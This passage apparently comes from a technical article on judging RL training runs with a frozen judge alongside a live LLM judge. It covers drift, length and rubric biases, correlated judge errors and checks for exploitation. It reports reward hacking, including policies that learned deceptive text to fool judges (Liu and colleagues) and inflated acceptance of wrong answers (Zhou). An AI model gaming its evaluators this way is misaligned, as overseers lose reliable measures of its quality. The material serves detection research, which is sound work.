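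In one attempt, the customer wanted an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet for less than $130. The program bought one in the right colors for $100, but it measured 2 feet by 8 feet. The true reward was 0.83 because only the size was wrong. A judge with a fixed rubric gave the purchase 0.32, partly because it wrongly flagged the price, while the evolved judge gave it 0.83.

Teng and colleagues had both judges score the same 500 attempts. The evolved judge's average error was 0.181, compared with 0.282 for the fixed one. The mean scores below follow from the average errors that they report for each kind of outcome:

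| True outcome | Attempts | True mean reward | Fixed judge | Evolved judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | 15 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Partial success | 287 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Complete success | 198 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| All attempts | 500 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

Both judges underrated the attempts on average, but the evolved judge was much closer to the truth than the fixed one. If the evolved judge were the live judge and the fixed one the frozen judge, the gap would be 0.18, and someone who trusted the frozen judge would wrongly conclude that the live judge was overrating the attempts.

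The same suspicion would be correct for the 15 complete failures. The evolved judge gave them 0.40 on average, although they deserved 0. It also scored them only 0.19 points below partial successes, compared with 0.27 for the fixed judge. The smaller gap could matter if the judge supplied the reward for GRPO, which learns from such differences. The average over all attempts hides this problem because complete failures made up only 3% of them.

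Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern recurred in a second set of 500 attempts from a shopping program developed under the fixed judge. In that set, the evolved judge was again more accurate overall, but its average error on 22 complete failures was 0.301, compared with 0.152 for the fixed judge.

The evolved judge still guided searches better than the fixed judge. Searches that started from a basic program reached an average true reward of 0.78 with the evolved judge and 0.70 with the fixed one. On new shopping tasks, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70. Each average comes from five searches.

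The experiment differs from ordinary training with a changing judge in two ways. The researchers finished revising the judge before they used it, so the judge and the shopping programs never evolved together. The fixed judge was also a separate design, not the evolved judge's starting version. The table therefore shows how to read a gap between an older and a better judge, but it doesn't measure an early copy of the evolved judge.

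### Keeping the first checkpoint as the judge

One proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, is to keep the first checkpoint as the judge. This is appealing when the same model writes and grades the answers, because the first checkpoint hasn't been through the training loop, so training can't have taught it to be lenient towards the model's later answers. The developer also only has to save the checkpoint, which takes almost no work.

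Whether this is a good idea depends on how the first checkpoint is used. If it supplies the reward, it prevents the kind of deterioration Sarr found, but the policy can still exploit the judge's original mistakes, as happened with the title-only essays in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

The first checkpoint is an early copy of the live judge and works well for measuring drift. But it is unreliable for judging whether a change in the live judge is good, because it may not detect what has improved. For example, the updated DynamicRubric generator could separate the two hurricane answers, which the untrained one couldn't do. Treating the first checkpoint's score as correct would count every improvement in the judge as drift.

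### Comparing both judges with the truth

To find out whether the judge got better or worse, the developer can compare the original and current judges' scores with independent grades for some of the current policy's answers. The grades can come from an answer key or from people who haven't seen either judge's scores.

Suppose two runs both have a gap of 1.4 against an early copy:

| | Original judge | Current judge | Independent grade |
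|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 6.2 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Second run | 6.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

In the first run, the original judge is off by 0.1 and the current one by 1.3, so training has made the judge too lenient. In the second, the original judge has the larger error, and training has corrected a judge that would have underrated the new answers. If a judge's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of its mean error over 100 graded answers is 0.2, which is small enough to tell these runs apart.

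This comparison works only if the people and the judges use the scale in the same way. It would also have counted the score shift in Meta-Rewarding as a fault, even though the judge's rankings had remained intact. Comparing rankings avoids both problems. The developer samples two answers from the current model for each of 200 prompts and asks people which is better. Only the pairs that the two judges order differently can show which judge is more accurate. If the current judge agrees with people on 41 of 60 such pairs, it is probably the better judge. If the two judges were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

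The answers used to test the judge have to come from the current policy, because a judge's accuracy on other answers may not carry over. Meta-Rewarding measured its judge's correlation with human judgments on human-written answers, and suggests this may be why the improvement didn't last into later rounds.

A random sample can also miss rare failures. If complete failures are as rare as they were in JET, 100 random answers will contain about three. JET's fixed judge gave complete failures much lower scores than the evolved one did, so the developer can look for more of them among answers that only the original judge scores low. The averages should exclude these extra answers, because the developer chose them for the judges' disagreement.

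## When the gap widens because the frozen judge is wrong

A frozen judge gives a given answer the same score throughout a run, apart from noise. Its accuracy can still fall, because the policy's answers change and the judge may be worse at scoring the new ones. If it underrates them, the gap widens even though the live judge is right.

### Problems the frozen judge can't solve

Grading a mathematics answer without a key usually means solving the problem. Once the policy solves problems better than the frozen judge does, the judge will mark some correct answers wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such errors can completely reverse a ranking.

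Their example uses questions with two possible answers and a judge that marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Suppose the judge gets a share $a$ of the questions right. The policy gets all of those right and some others too, for a total share of $b$. The two then differ only on the questions where the policy is right and the judge is wrong, so the judge gives the policy a score of

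$$1 - (b - a).$$

Each point of accuracy that the policy gains costs it a point of score.

The same reasoning gives a curve for a whole training run. Suppose that early on, the policy gets right only questions that the judge also gets right. Its score is then $1 - (a - b)$, which rises as the policy improves. With a judge that is 80% accurate, the scores are:

| Policy's true accuracy | Frozen judge's score |
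|---|---|
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% |

The frozen score rises, peaks when the policy matches the judge, and then falls, even though the policy improves the whole time. A live judge with access to the correct answers would show a steady rise. The frozen score's curve would look just like the rise and fall that researchers have attributed to exploitation.

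Real models' mistakes don't follow such a neat pattern. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade ten leading models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where Llama 3 70B itself answers 79% of the questions correctly. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

The problem is smaller when judging is easier than answering. If a rubric states the correct dose, a judge can check for it without knowing any medicine. The medical and science experiments used detailed rubrics, so the judge's lack of ability probably doesn't explain their falling scores. Lack of ability is a greater concern when an early copy grades mathematics without an answer key. In self-rewarding training, the early copy is only as capable as the starting policy, so the policy surpasses the copy as soon as training improves it.

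### Unfamiliar answers

Even a judge trained for grading can lose accuracy when the answers come from better models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on olympiad-style mathematics, using three models and three training methods. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer to a problem and had to pick the right one. The training answers came from weaker models, which solved 17 to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, on answers from stronger models, which solved 42 to 50%.

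The old judges' errors on the stronger models' answers seem to come partly from unfamiliarity, though those models' wrong answers may also be harder to spot. New judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better than the old judges on the same test, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine new judges were also less accurate on the weaker models' answers than on the stronger models', the opposite of what difficulty alone would produce.

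The judges were also less accurate on unfamiliar questions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, their accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training. This loss should stay roughly constant in a frozen-judge measurement because the held-out prompts stay the same, but the loss from unfamiliar answers can grow as the policy changes.

These results come from comparing different models, and checkpoints from one run may differ less in ability. However, reinforcement learning can push a policy towards answers that no ordinary model would write. Lower accuracy also reduces the frozen judge's mean score only if its new mistakes mostly underrate answers.

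### Answers that resemble the judge's own

Language models tend to rate their own answers above those of other models, according to earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review. This self-preference cancels out of the change in the gap if the frozen judge overrates the policy by the same amount throughout the run, but not if training makes the policy's answers more or less like the judge's own.

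In self-rewarding training, a frozen judge that is an early copy of the model is especially prone to this problem, because it is the same model as the starting policy. If it favours its own style, it gives the starting policy's answers a bonus that shrinks as training changes that style. The frozen score can then fall behind the live score even if quality hasn't dropped. The bias is known, but the size of its effect over a training run is uncertain. An external judge from a different model family than the policy should reduce the effect.

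### Length and format

Training often makes answers longer. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the average answer grew to 4.1 times its original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science under the weak live judge. Under the strong live judge, it grew to 2.8 and 1.6 times. Dorner and colleagues cite studies in which judges preferred longer answers and lists regardless of quality. A frozen judge that prefers longer answers would score the policy higher as its answers grew, while one that penalises length would score it lower and widen the gap.

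The instructions alone can determine how a judge treats long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained on the strong live judge and had their three-model panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. The average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

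| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict to the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria also contained more false claims.

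This explanation is plausible, but the comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral about length, because the model making it was told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The number of false claims also rose mainly because the answers made more claims in total. The share that were false was essentially unrelated to how many inclusion criteria an answer met. Both verdicts came from language models, so they don't settle whether people would find the longer answers worse. A developer who cares most about completeness could reasonably agree with the rubric-based verdict.

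### Whether a constant bias can explain a falling score

The argument by Yang and colleagues that a constant bias can't make the frozen score fall answers some of these doubts. If the frozen judge's error is the same constant $c$ for every policy, and $q$ is again the true quality, then

$$s(F,P_t) - s(F,P_0) = [q(P_t) + c] - [q(P_0) + c] = q(P_t) - q(P_0).$$

The bias cancels, so a fall in the score means an equal fall in quality.

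The argument also works when the judge's error rates are constant but its bias isn't. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good answers rises from 40% to 80%, the share it accepts rises from 48% to 76%. The judge overrates the policy by 8 points at first and underrates it by 4 later, so the gap with a perfect live judge grows by 12 points. But the frozen score still rises, and would fall only if the judge's error rates changed as well, for example if it began accepting fewer than 55% of good answers.

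The argument fails, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, when the judge treats some kinds of answer differently and training changes the mix. Suppose short answers deserve a 6 and long ones a 7. The frozen judge scores short answers correctly but gives long ones 3 points too few. If the live judge is perfectly accurate, the means are:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long answers | 10% | 80% |
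| True quality and live score | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Frozen score | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The frozen score falls by 1.4 while quality rises by 0.7. The judge's bias on each kind of answer stays constant, but its average bias changes because the policy writes more long answers.

We can still estimate how large such a change would have to be. In Yang and colleagues' science run with the largest policy, the external score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. If the judge was accurate at the peak and quality didn't fall afterwards, then by the end the judge would have had to wrongly reject about a third of the criteria that the answers met. That seems like a lot for a strong model with explicit criteria. Since the late answers were mostly empty templates, a real fall in quality is more likely. The 3-point decline in medicine is much weaker evidence of a real fall, because a small change in the judge's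 errors could produce it.

### How to tell which judge is at fault

Four checks can help a developer work out why the gap has widened:

| Check | Result that points to the live judge | Result that points to the frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of disagreements | The frozen judge is usually right, both early and late in training | The frozen judge is usually right early but often wrong late |
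| Break scores down by criterion | The frozen score falls on criteria that require specific content, and the content is missing | The frozen score falls mainly on matters of style, or on criteria that the answers plainly meet |
| Add a second frozen judge from another family | Its score also falls | Its score rises with the live score |
| Compare the frozen judge with people on recent answers | It doesn't underrate answers more than it did at the start | It now underrates answers much more than before |

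Both judges can be at fault, in which case the checks will give mixed results.

**Reading disagreements** is probably the best first check because people need to label only the cases where the judges disagree, as when comparing two versions of the live judge. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) applies the same principle to comparisons between two versions of a model. If two judges disagree on 40% of criteria, a random sample of 100 criteria would contain only about 40 useful cases.

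The person reading the disagreements shouldn't know which judge gave which verdict. When Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain disagreements between the live judge and the panel, they asked it why the live judge "was fooled". The explanations help describe the disagreements, but they aren't evidence that the panel was right, because that was already assumed in the question.

The sample also needs to include both early and late answers. If the frozen judge is right in 40 of 50 early disagreements but only 22 of 50 late ones, it is probably less accurate on the policy's current answers than on its earlier ones. If it is right in 40 of 50 both times but disagreements have become more common, the live judge is more likely to be the problem.

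**Breaking scores down.** In Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter runs with and without rubric dropout, the external judge's pass rates at step 600 included:

| Type of criterion | Ordinary training | Half of criteria left out |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Medicine: awareness of context | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |

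The largest differences were in criteria that require substance, while the communication criteria showed no clear difference. This is evidence that the ordinary policy's answers really were worse, because if the external judge's scores had reflected only style, the communication criteria should have differed clearly. The evidence is limited because each column comes from one run per subject and the comparison is between two policies, not between early and late checkpoints of one.

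It also helps to break scores down by answer length. In the example with short and long answers, the frozen score stays at 6 for short answers and 4 for long ones throughout training. The developer would see that the fall comes entirely from the growing share of long answers. The scores would look the same if long answers really deserved a 4, so people still need to grade some of the long answers.

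A second frozen judge should come from a different model family than the first, because models in the same family may share biases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used one model family for all its agents and judges, and acknowledges that the faults it found could affect language-model judges in general or only that family.

The developer should check whether the two judges' scores move in the same direction, not whether their levels match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to vary more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison without rubrics, all three panel members rated the trained policy lower overall, but the drop was 0.74 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.94 for GPT-5.4 and 1.39 for Gemini 3 Pro.

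The three models also had the same instructions, and the panel reversed its preference when it used the rubrics. A second judge from another family therefore can't rule out a fault in the instructions. To test for one, the developer can have one of the frozen judges re-score the saved answers with different instructions. If the decline disappears, people should grade the answers before the developer blames the live judge.

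**Comparing the frozen judge with people.** The usual measure is the rate at which the judge agrees with people, but this rate can stay the same while the judge's bias grows. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of criteria both early and late in training. Early on, it wrongly accepts 5% and wrongly rejects 5%, so its errors cancel in the mean score. Late in training, it wrongly rejects 10% and wrongly accepts none, so its mean score is 10 percentage points too low. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the agreement rate is $r$, the bias can be as large as $1 - r$ in either direction.

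The developer should therefore count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. In this example, with 200 unrelated criteria graded at each checkpoint, the change in bias has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 10-point shift would be clear. The developer should also split the counts by kind of answer because, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, uneven accuracy across an evaluation set can bias the result.

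The same human grades can correct the frozen judge's mean score. If the judge scores $N$ answers and people also grade another $n$ of the policy's answers, the corrected mean is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - F_j),$$

where $F$ is the frozen judge's score and $H$ is the human grade. The second term estimates how far the judge is off on average and adds it back. The developer has to estimate it again for each checkpoint, since the judge's bias may have changed.

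This correction saves only a limited amount of human grading. For pass-or-fail grades, Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the policy, even the best unbiased correction at most doubles the effective size of the human sample. For example, 200 human grades combined with any number of judge scores are at best as informative as 400 human grades alone. The savings can be larger when judging is much easier than answering, but in their tests on MMLU with pass-or-fail scores, the gain exceeded a doubling only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

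## When the gap stays narrow because both judges make the same errors

The gap depends only on the difference between the two judges' errors. If both judges overrate an answer by two points, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. The developer sees two rising scores that agree closely, as they would in a successful run.

### How much of the overrating the gap reveals

Suppose we choose the policy's answers by best-of-$n$ sampling on the live judge's score. Much like training, this favours answers that the judge overrates. Each answer has a true quality $V$. The live judge's score is $V + e$ and the frozen judge's score is $V + h$, where $e$ and $h$ are errors. $V$, $e$ and $h$ are normally distributed with mean zero. The errors are independent of $V$ but have correlation $r$ with each other.

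If the chosen answer has live score $L$, the expected quality and errors are

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid L] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,L, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e \mid L] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,L, \qquad \mathbb{E}[h \mid L] = \frac{r\,\sigma_e\sigma_h}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,L,$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The live judge's overstatement is the average of $e$ over the chosen answers, and the gap is the average of $e - h$. Dividing one by the other gives

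$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{overstatement}} = 1 - r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_e}.$$

When the two judges' errors are equally large, the gap is only $1 - r$ times the overstatement.

For example, let all three standard deviations be 1, let $r$ be 0.6, and let the policy choose from 16 answers. Live scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the chosen answer's live score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error each contribute 1.25. The frozen judge overrates the answer by 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 and gives it 2.00. The gap is 0.50, although the live judge overstates quality by 1.25.

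Other correlations give different gaps for exactly the same answers:

| Correlation of errors | True quality | Live score | Frozen score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |

The last row shows an early copy of a live judge that never changes. In every row, the chosen answer is 1.25 better than an average one, so a gap can open while quality rises.

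The gap also depends on the relative size of the two judges' errors. If the frozen judge's errors are twice as large as the live judge's and $r$ is still 0.6, the ratio is −0.2, and the frozen judge rates the chosen answers even higher than the live judge does. If its errors are half as large, the gap is 70% of the overstatement.

A developer who knew $r$ could divide the gap by $1 - r$ to recover the overstatement, but the result is very sensitive to $r$. With a gap of 0.50, an $r$ of 0.4 implies an overstatement of 0.83, and an $r$ of 0.8 implies 2.50. The developer also can't determine $r$ from the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone can't identify an error common to all the judges, however many judges there are.

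The model also assumes that the errors are independent of quality, so choosing an answer with a higher live score always raises expected quality. This is too optimistic about training, because a real policy can find kinds of answer that raise both judges' scores without being any better.

### Measurements of shared errors

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of accurate models,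 even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same thing in judges. Each judge read two answers and picked the better one, and the researchers compared its choice with the dataset's label. The results on 400 pairs were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
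| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |

Choosing a judge from another company made little difference among the leading models. Pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as pairs of Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. If the same correlations held for scores, a frozen judge from a rival company would reveal slightly more than half of the overstatement. A small open-weight judge would reveal nearly 90%, even allowing for its larger errors, but its scores would be much noisier.

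Wrong labels may account for some of these correlations. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and each judge also makes its own mistakes at random on 3% of pairs. When a label is wrong, two good judges will usually both pick the better answer, and both will be marked wrong. Their measured accuracy would be 92% and the correlation between their errors about 0.59, close to the figures for the three leading models, even though their real mistakes are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation for their main group of open-weight judges. But those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect, so the result is less reassuring for the leading models.

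Afrin and Shihab show that the same thing happens with scores. Subtracting a noisy reference grade from two judges' scores puts the same noise into both error estimates. In the earlier example, a reference with a noise variance of 0.5 would raise the measured correlation from 0.6 to 0.73. They address this by using two references with independent errors. For example, one person's grades can be used to calculate the live judge's errors and another person's to calculate the frozen judge's. The graders' noise then drops out of the covariance between the judges' errors.

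Two language models are a poor substitute for the two people. Afrin and Shihab compared two reference judges from different model families and found that the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The reference judges could also share errors with the judges under test, which would hide what the developer wants to measure.

Judges of different types can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when allowed to reason at length. Possible causes given in the paper include literal readings of the rubric, conventions that the rubric doesn't state, similar training and reluctance to give top marks, but its data can't distinguish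 between them. If the rubric is the cause, changing the judge model won't help much.

### Why adding judges may not widen the gap

In the selection model, replacing the frozen judge with a panel of similar judges doesn't change the expected gap. Suppose each panel member makes errors that are as large as the live judge's and have a correlation of 0.6 with them. Each member overrates the chosen answers by 0.75 on average, so the panel's mean does too. The gap is 0.50 with one such judge or a hundred. To widen it, a developer has to add judges whose errors are less correlated with the live judge's.

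A panel does reduce noise, though by less than its size suggests. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. By this formula, the ten judges reduced noise about as much as 3.5 independent judges would. Treating their votes as independent also exaggerated statistical significance. On one set of prompts, it produced a significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that allowed for shared errors found none.

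Preference models can also fail in the same way, as Bai and colleagues warned about the two in their experiment. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of preference models. Groups whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, worked better than groups that differed only in their later fine-tuning. But even with separate pretraining, all the members could be exploited in many of the same ways.

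Changing the random seed adds even less variety than changing the model. When Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their seed, the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Panels still have some value. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores led to a correct choice slightly more often than using a single judge, and reduced the overstatement. But the panel chose a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, while about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

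In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of judges supplied the reward. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but the run eventually failed. The panel's score kept rising while accuracy on school math problems fell, so the policy had apparently found answers that several judges overrated.

### Training can create shared errors

Correlations measured before training may understate the problem, because training can move the policy towards answers that many judges overrate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied this with school mathematics problems, whose answers a program could check. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote answers and judged them without seeing the answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share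 that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

Zhou also had other models judge the answers. The table shows the result each would have given as a frozen judge, calculated from the error rates for one of the three training runs. In that run, the live judge's acceptance rate rose by 20 points.

| Frozen judge | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 54% | 58% | 15 points |
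| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 81% | 93% | 8 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 65% | 80% | 5 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 66% | 85% | 1 point |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 50% | 57% | 14 points |

The live judge's overstatement grew by 21 points. The frozen Llama judge revealed about three-quarters of that growth, while the smaller of the two Qwen judges revealed almost none. Every frozen judge's score rose, though the answers were no more accurate. A developer using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge would have seen the live and frozen scores both climb by about 20 points and probably concluded that the run had succeeded.

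A panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one training run. Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges helped little. The panel did worse in the other two runs, and its average across all three was 65%. Pairwise correlations between the judges' decisions on wrong answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.38.

Many of these shared errors were new. After training, all three judges accepted wrong answers to 255 problems for which they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. For 117 of those problems, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. Using the strict panel as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that took no part in training rose from 56% to 85%.

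Large overstatement was possible because Zhou had the policy answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so the overstatement could reach about 80 points. With normal reasoning, the policy started at 84% accuracy and the overstatement after training was only 9 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge's scores became inflated in only three of five runs.

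Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the live and reference judges shared errors on open-ended tasks. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used these as live judges. Some live judges gave a score immediately. Others were trained on the reference judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

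With the non-reasoning judges, the live score approached 9 while the reference score eventually fell, so the gap exposed the failure. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose high. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these runs and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write deceptive text that made its answers look appropriate to a judge. The reference judge still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behaviour.

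The deception also worked on a judge outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Arena-Hard uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, so a different judge model with a different grading format would have missed the failure too. However, OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show whether another company's model would have caught it. The effect was weaker on the benchmark's difficult prompts, and policies built from two other models did less well.

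The reference judge did expose the failure when the live judges learned to reason without copying its reasoning. Policies trained on these live judges got high live scores but poor reference scores, even though the smaller judge agreed with the reference on ordinary answers almost as closely as its counterpart that had copied the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Copying may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses. But the live judges that copied were also more accurate, which could have pushed their policies towards tricks that fool stronger judges. Either way, a developer shouldn't use the same model to teach the live judge and to serve as the frozen judge.

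### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most useful result is that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, when it worked alone, solved 93% of the problems it was misjudging. When it saw the policy's answer first, it tended to accept that answer.

Zhou tried several instructions on a subset of 128 problems. When told to recompute the answer and reject the policy's answer if unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The acceptance rate for wrong answers fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. The same change reduced a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%.

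Two wrong answers rarely match by chance. If the judge chooses its answer independently, it accepts a policy's wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong. The policy can't raise that rate with a more persuasive explanation, because the explanation doesn't affect the judge's answer.

Zhou also used a version of this judge as the reward, hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

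Having a judge write its own solution first only works if the judge can solve the task. In a programming experiment, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and compared their verdicts with hidden tests. When the judges wrote their own solutions first, an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement fell from 38 to 23 points, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's overstatement rose from 59 to 64. A weak judge can underrate a policy that has become better than it at the task. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

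### When both judges use the same rubric

Shared errors can come from the instructions as well as the models. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the strong live judge, that judge and the three-model panel agreed closely because they applied the same rubric. But the panel preferred the trained medical policy when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't. If the rubric left out something important, both judges' scores left it out too, so neither the gap nor the exploitation rate could reveal the loss.

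The individual criteria show how this could happen. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those about including something, but fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for those about avoiding errors or unwanted content. The second group carried little weight, so this drop hardly affected the score.

Overall ratings given without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell in all four main runs. In medicine, they fell by about 2.3 points with the weak live judge and 1 point with the strong one. In science, they fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. A more accurate live judge reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. These ratings don't prove that the trained policy was worse for users, but they show that two closely matching scores can depend on a shared definition of quality.

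Re-scoring the saved answers with different instructions can be useful even when the gap is narrow. It is a warning sign if the frozen judge's scores rise with the original rubric but fall when the judge uses no rubric or one that someone else wrote.

### Choosing a frozen judge with different errors

The most useful difference between the judges is access to a correct answer, because persuasive writing doesn't affect a program that checks answers. Without an answer key, a judge that commits to its own answer is next best for problems it can solve. For open-ended work, the developer has to rely on differences in model and rubric. A different model can expose mistakes in applying the rubric, and a different rubric can expose things the original omitted. Models that differ only in training data or random seed give much weaker protection against shared errors.

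A developer can test candidate frozen judges before training. The live judge chooses the best of 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, and people grade the chosen answers along with one random answer to each prompt. For each judge, the developer calculates how much more it overrates the chosen answers than the random ones, which removes any constant difference between the judge's scores and people's grades. In the earlier example, the live judge's figure would be about 1.25. A candidate with a figure of 0.75 would reveal 40% of the overstatement, and one with 0.40 would reveal 68%.

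This test is more relevant than checking agreement on ordinary answers because it uses answers that the live judge already scores highly. It still can't cover every kind of answer that training will produce. Many of the wrong answers that fooled all three of Zhou's judges appeared only after training, and the deceptive answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment became common only after 700 steps or more. The developer therefore needs to repeat the human grading on later checkpoints, even if the gap stays narrow.

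## Using the gap to stop training, choose checkpoints and replace the judge

A wide gap can be a false alarm and a narrow one can hide a failure, so developers shouldn't stop a run because of the gap alone. They also need to look at the two scores separately. With an external frozen judge, the main combinations are:

| Live score | Frozen score | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
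| Rising | Rising | Real improvement, or errors that both judges share | Continue, with human grading at a few checkpoints chosen in advance |
| Rising | Flat | Exploitation, a more lenient live judge, or improvement that the frozen judge can't detect | Pay for human grading now |
| Rising | Falling | Exploitation, or a frozen judge that underrates the new answers | Pause, keep the checkpoint with the best frozen score, and read disagreements |
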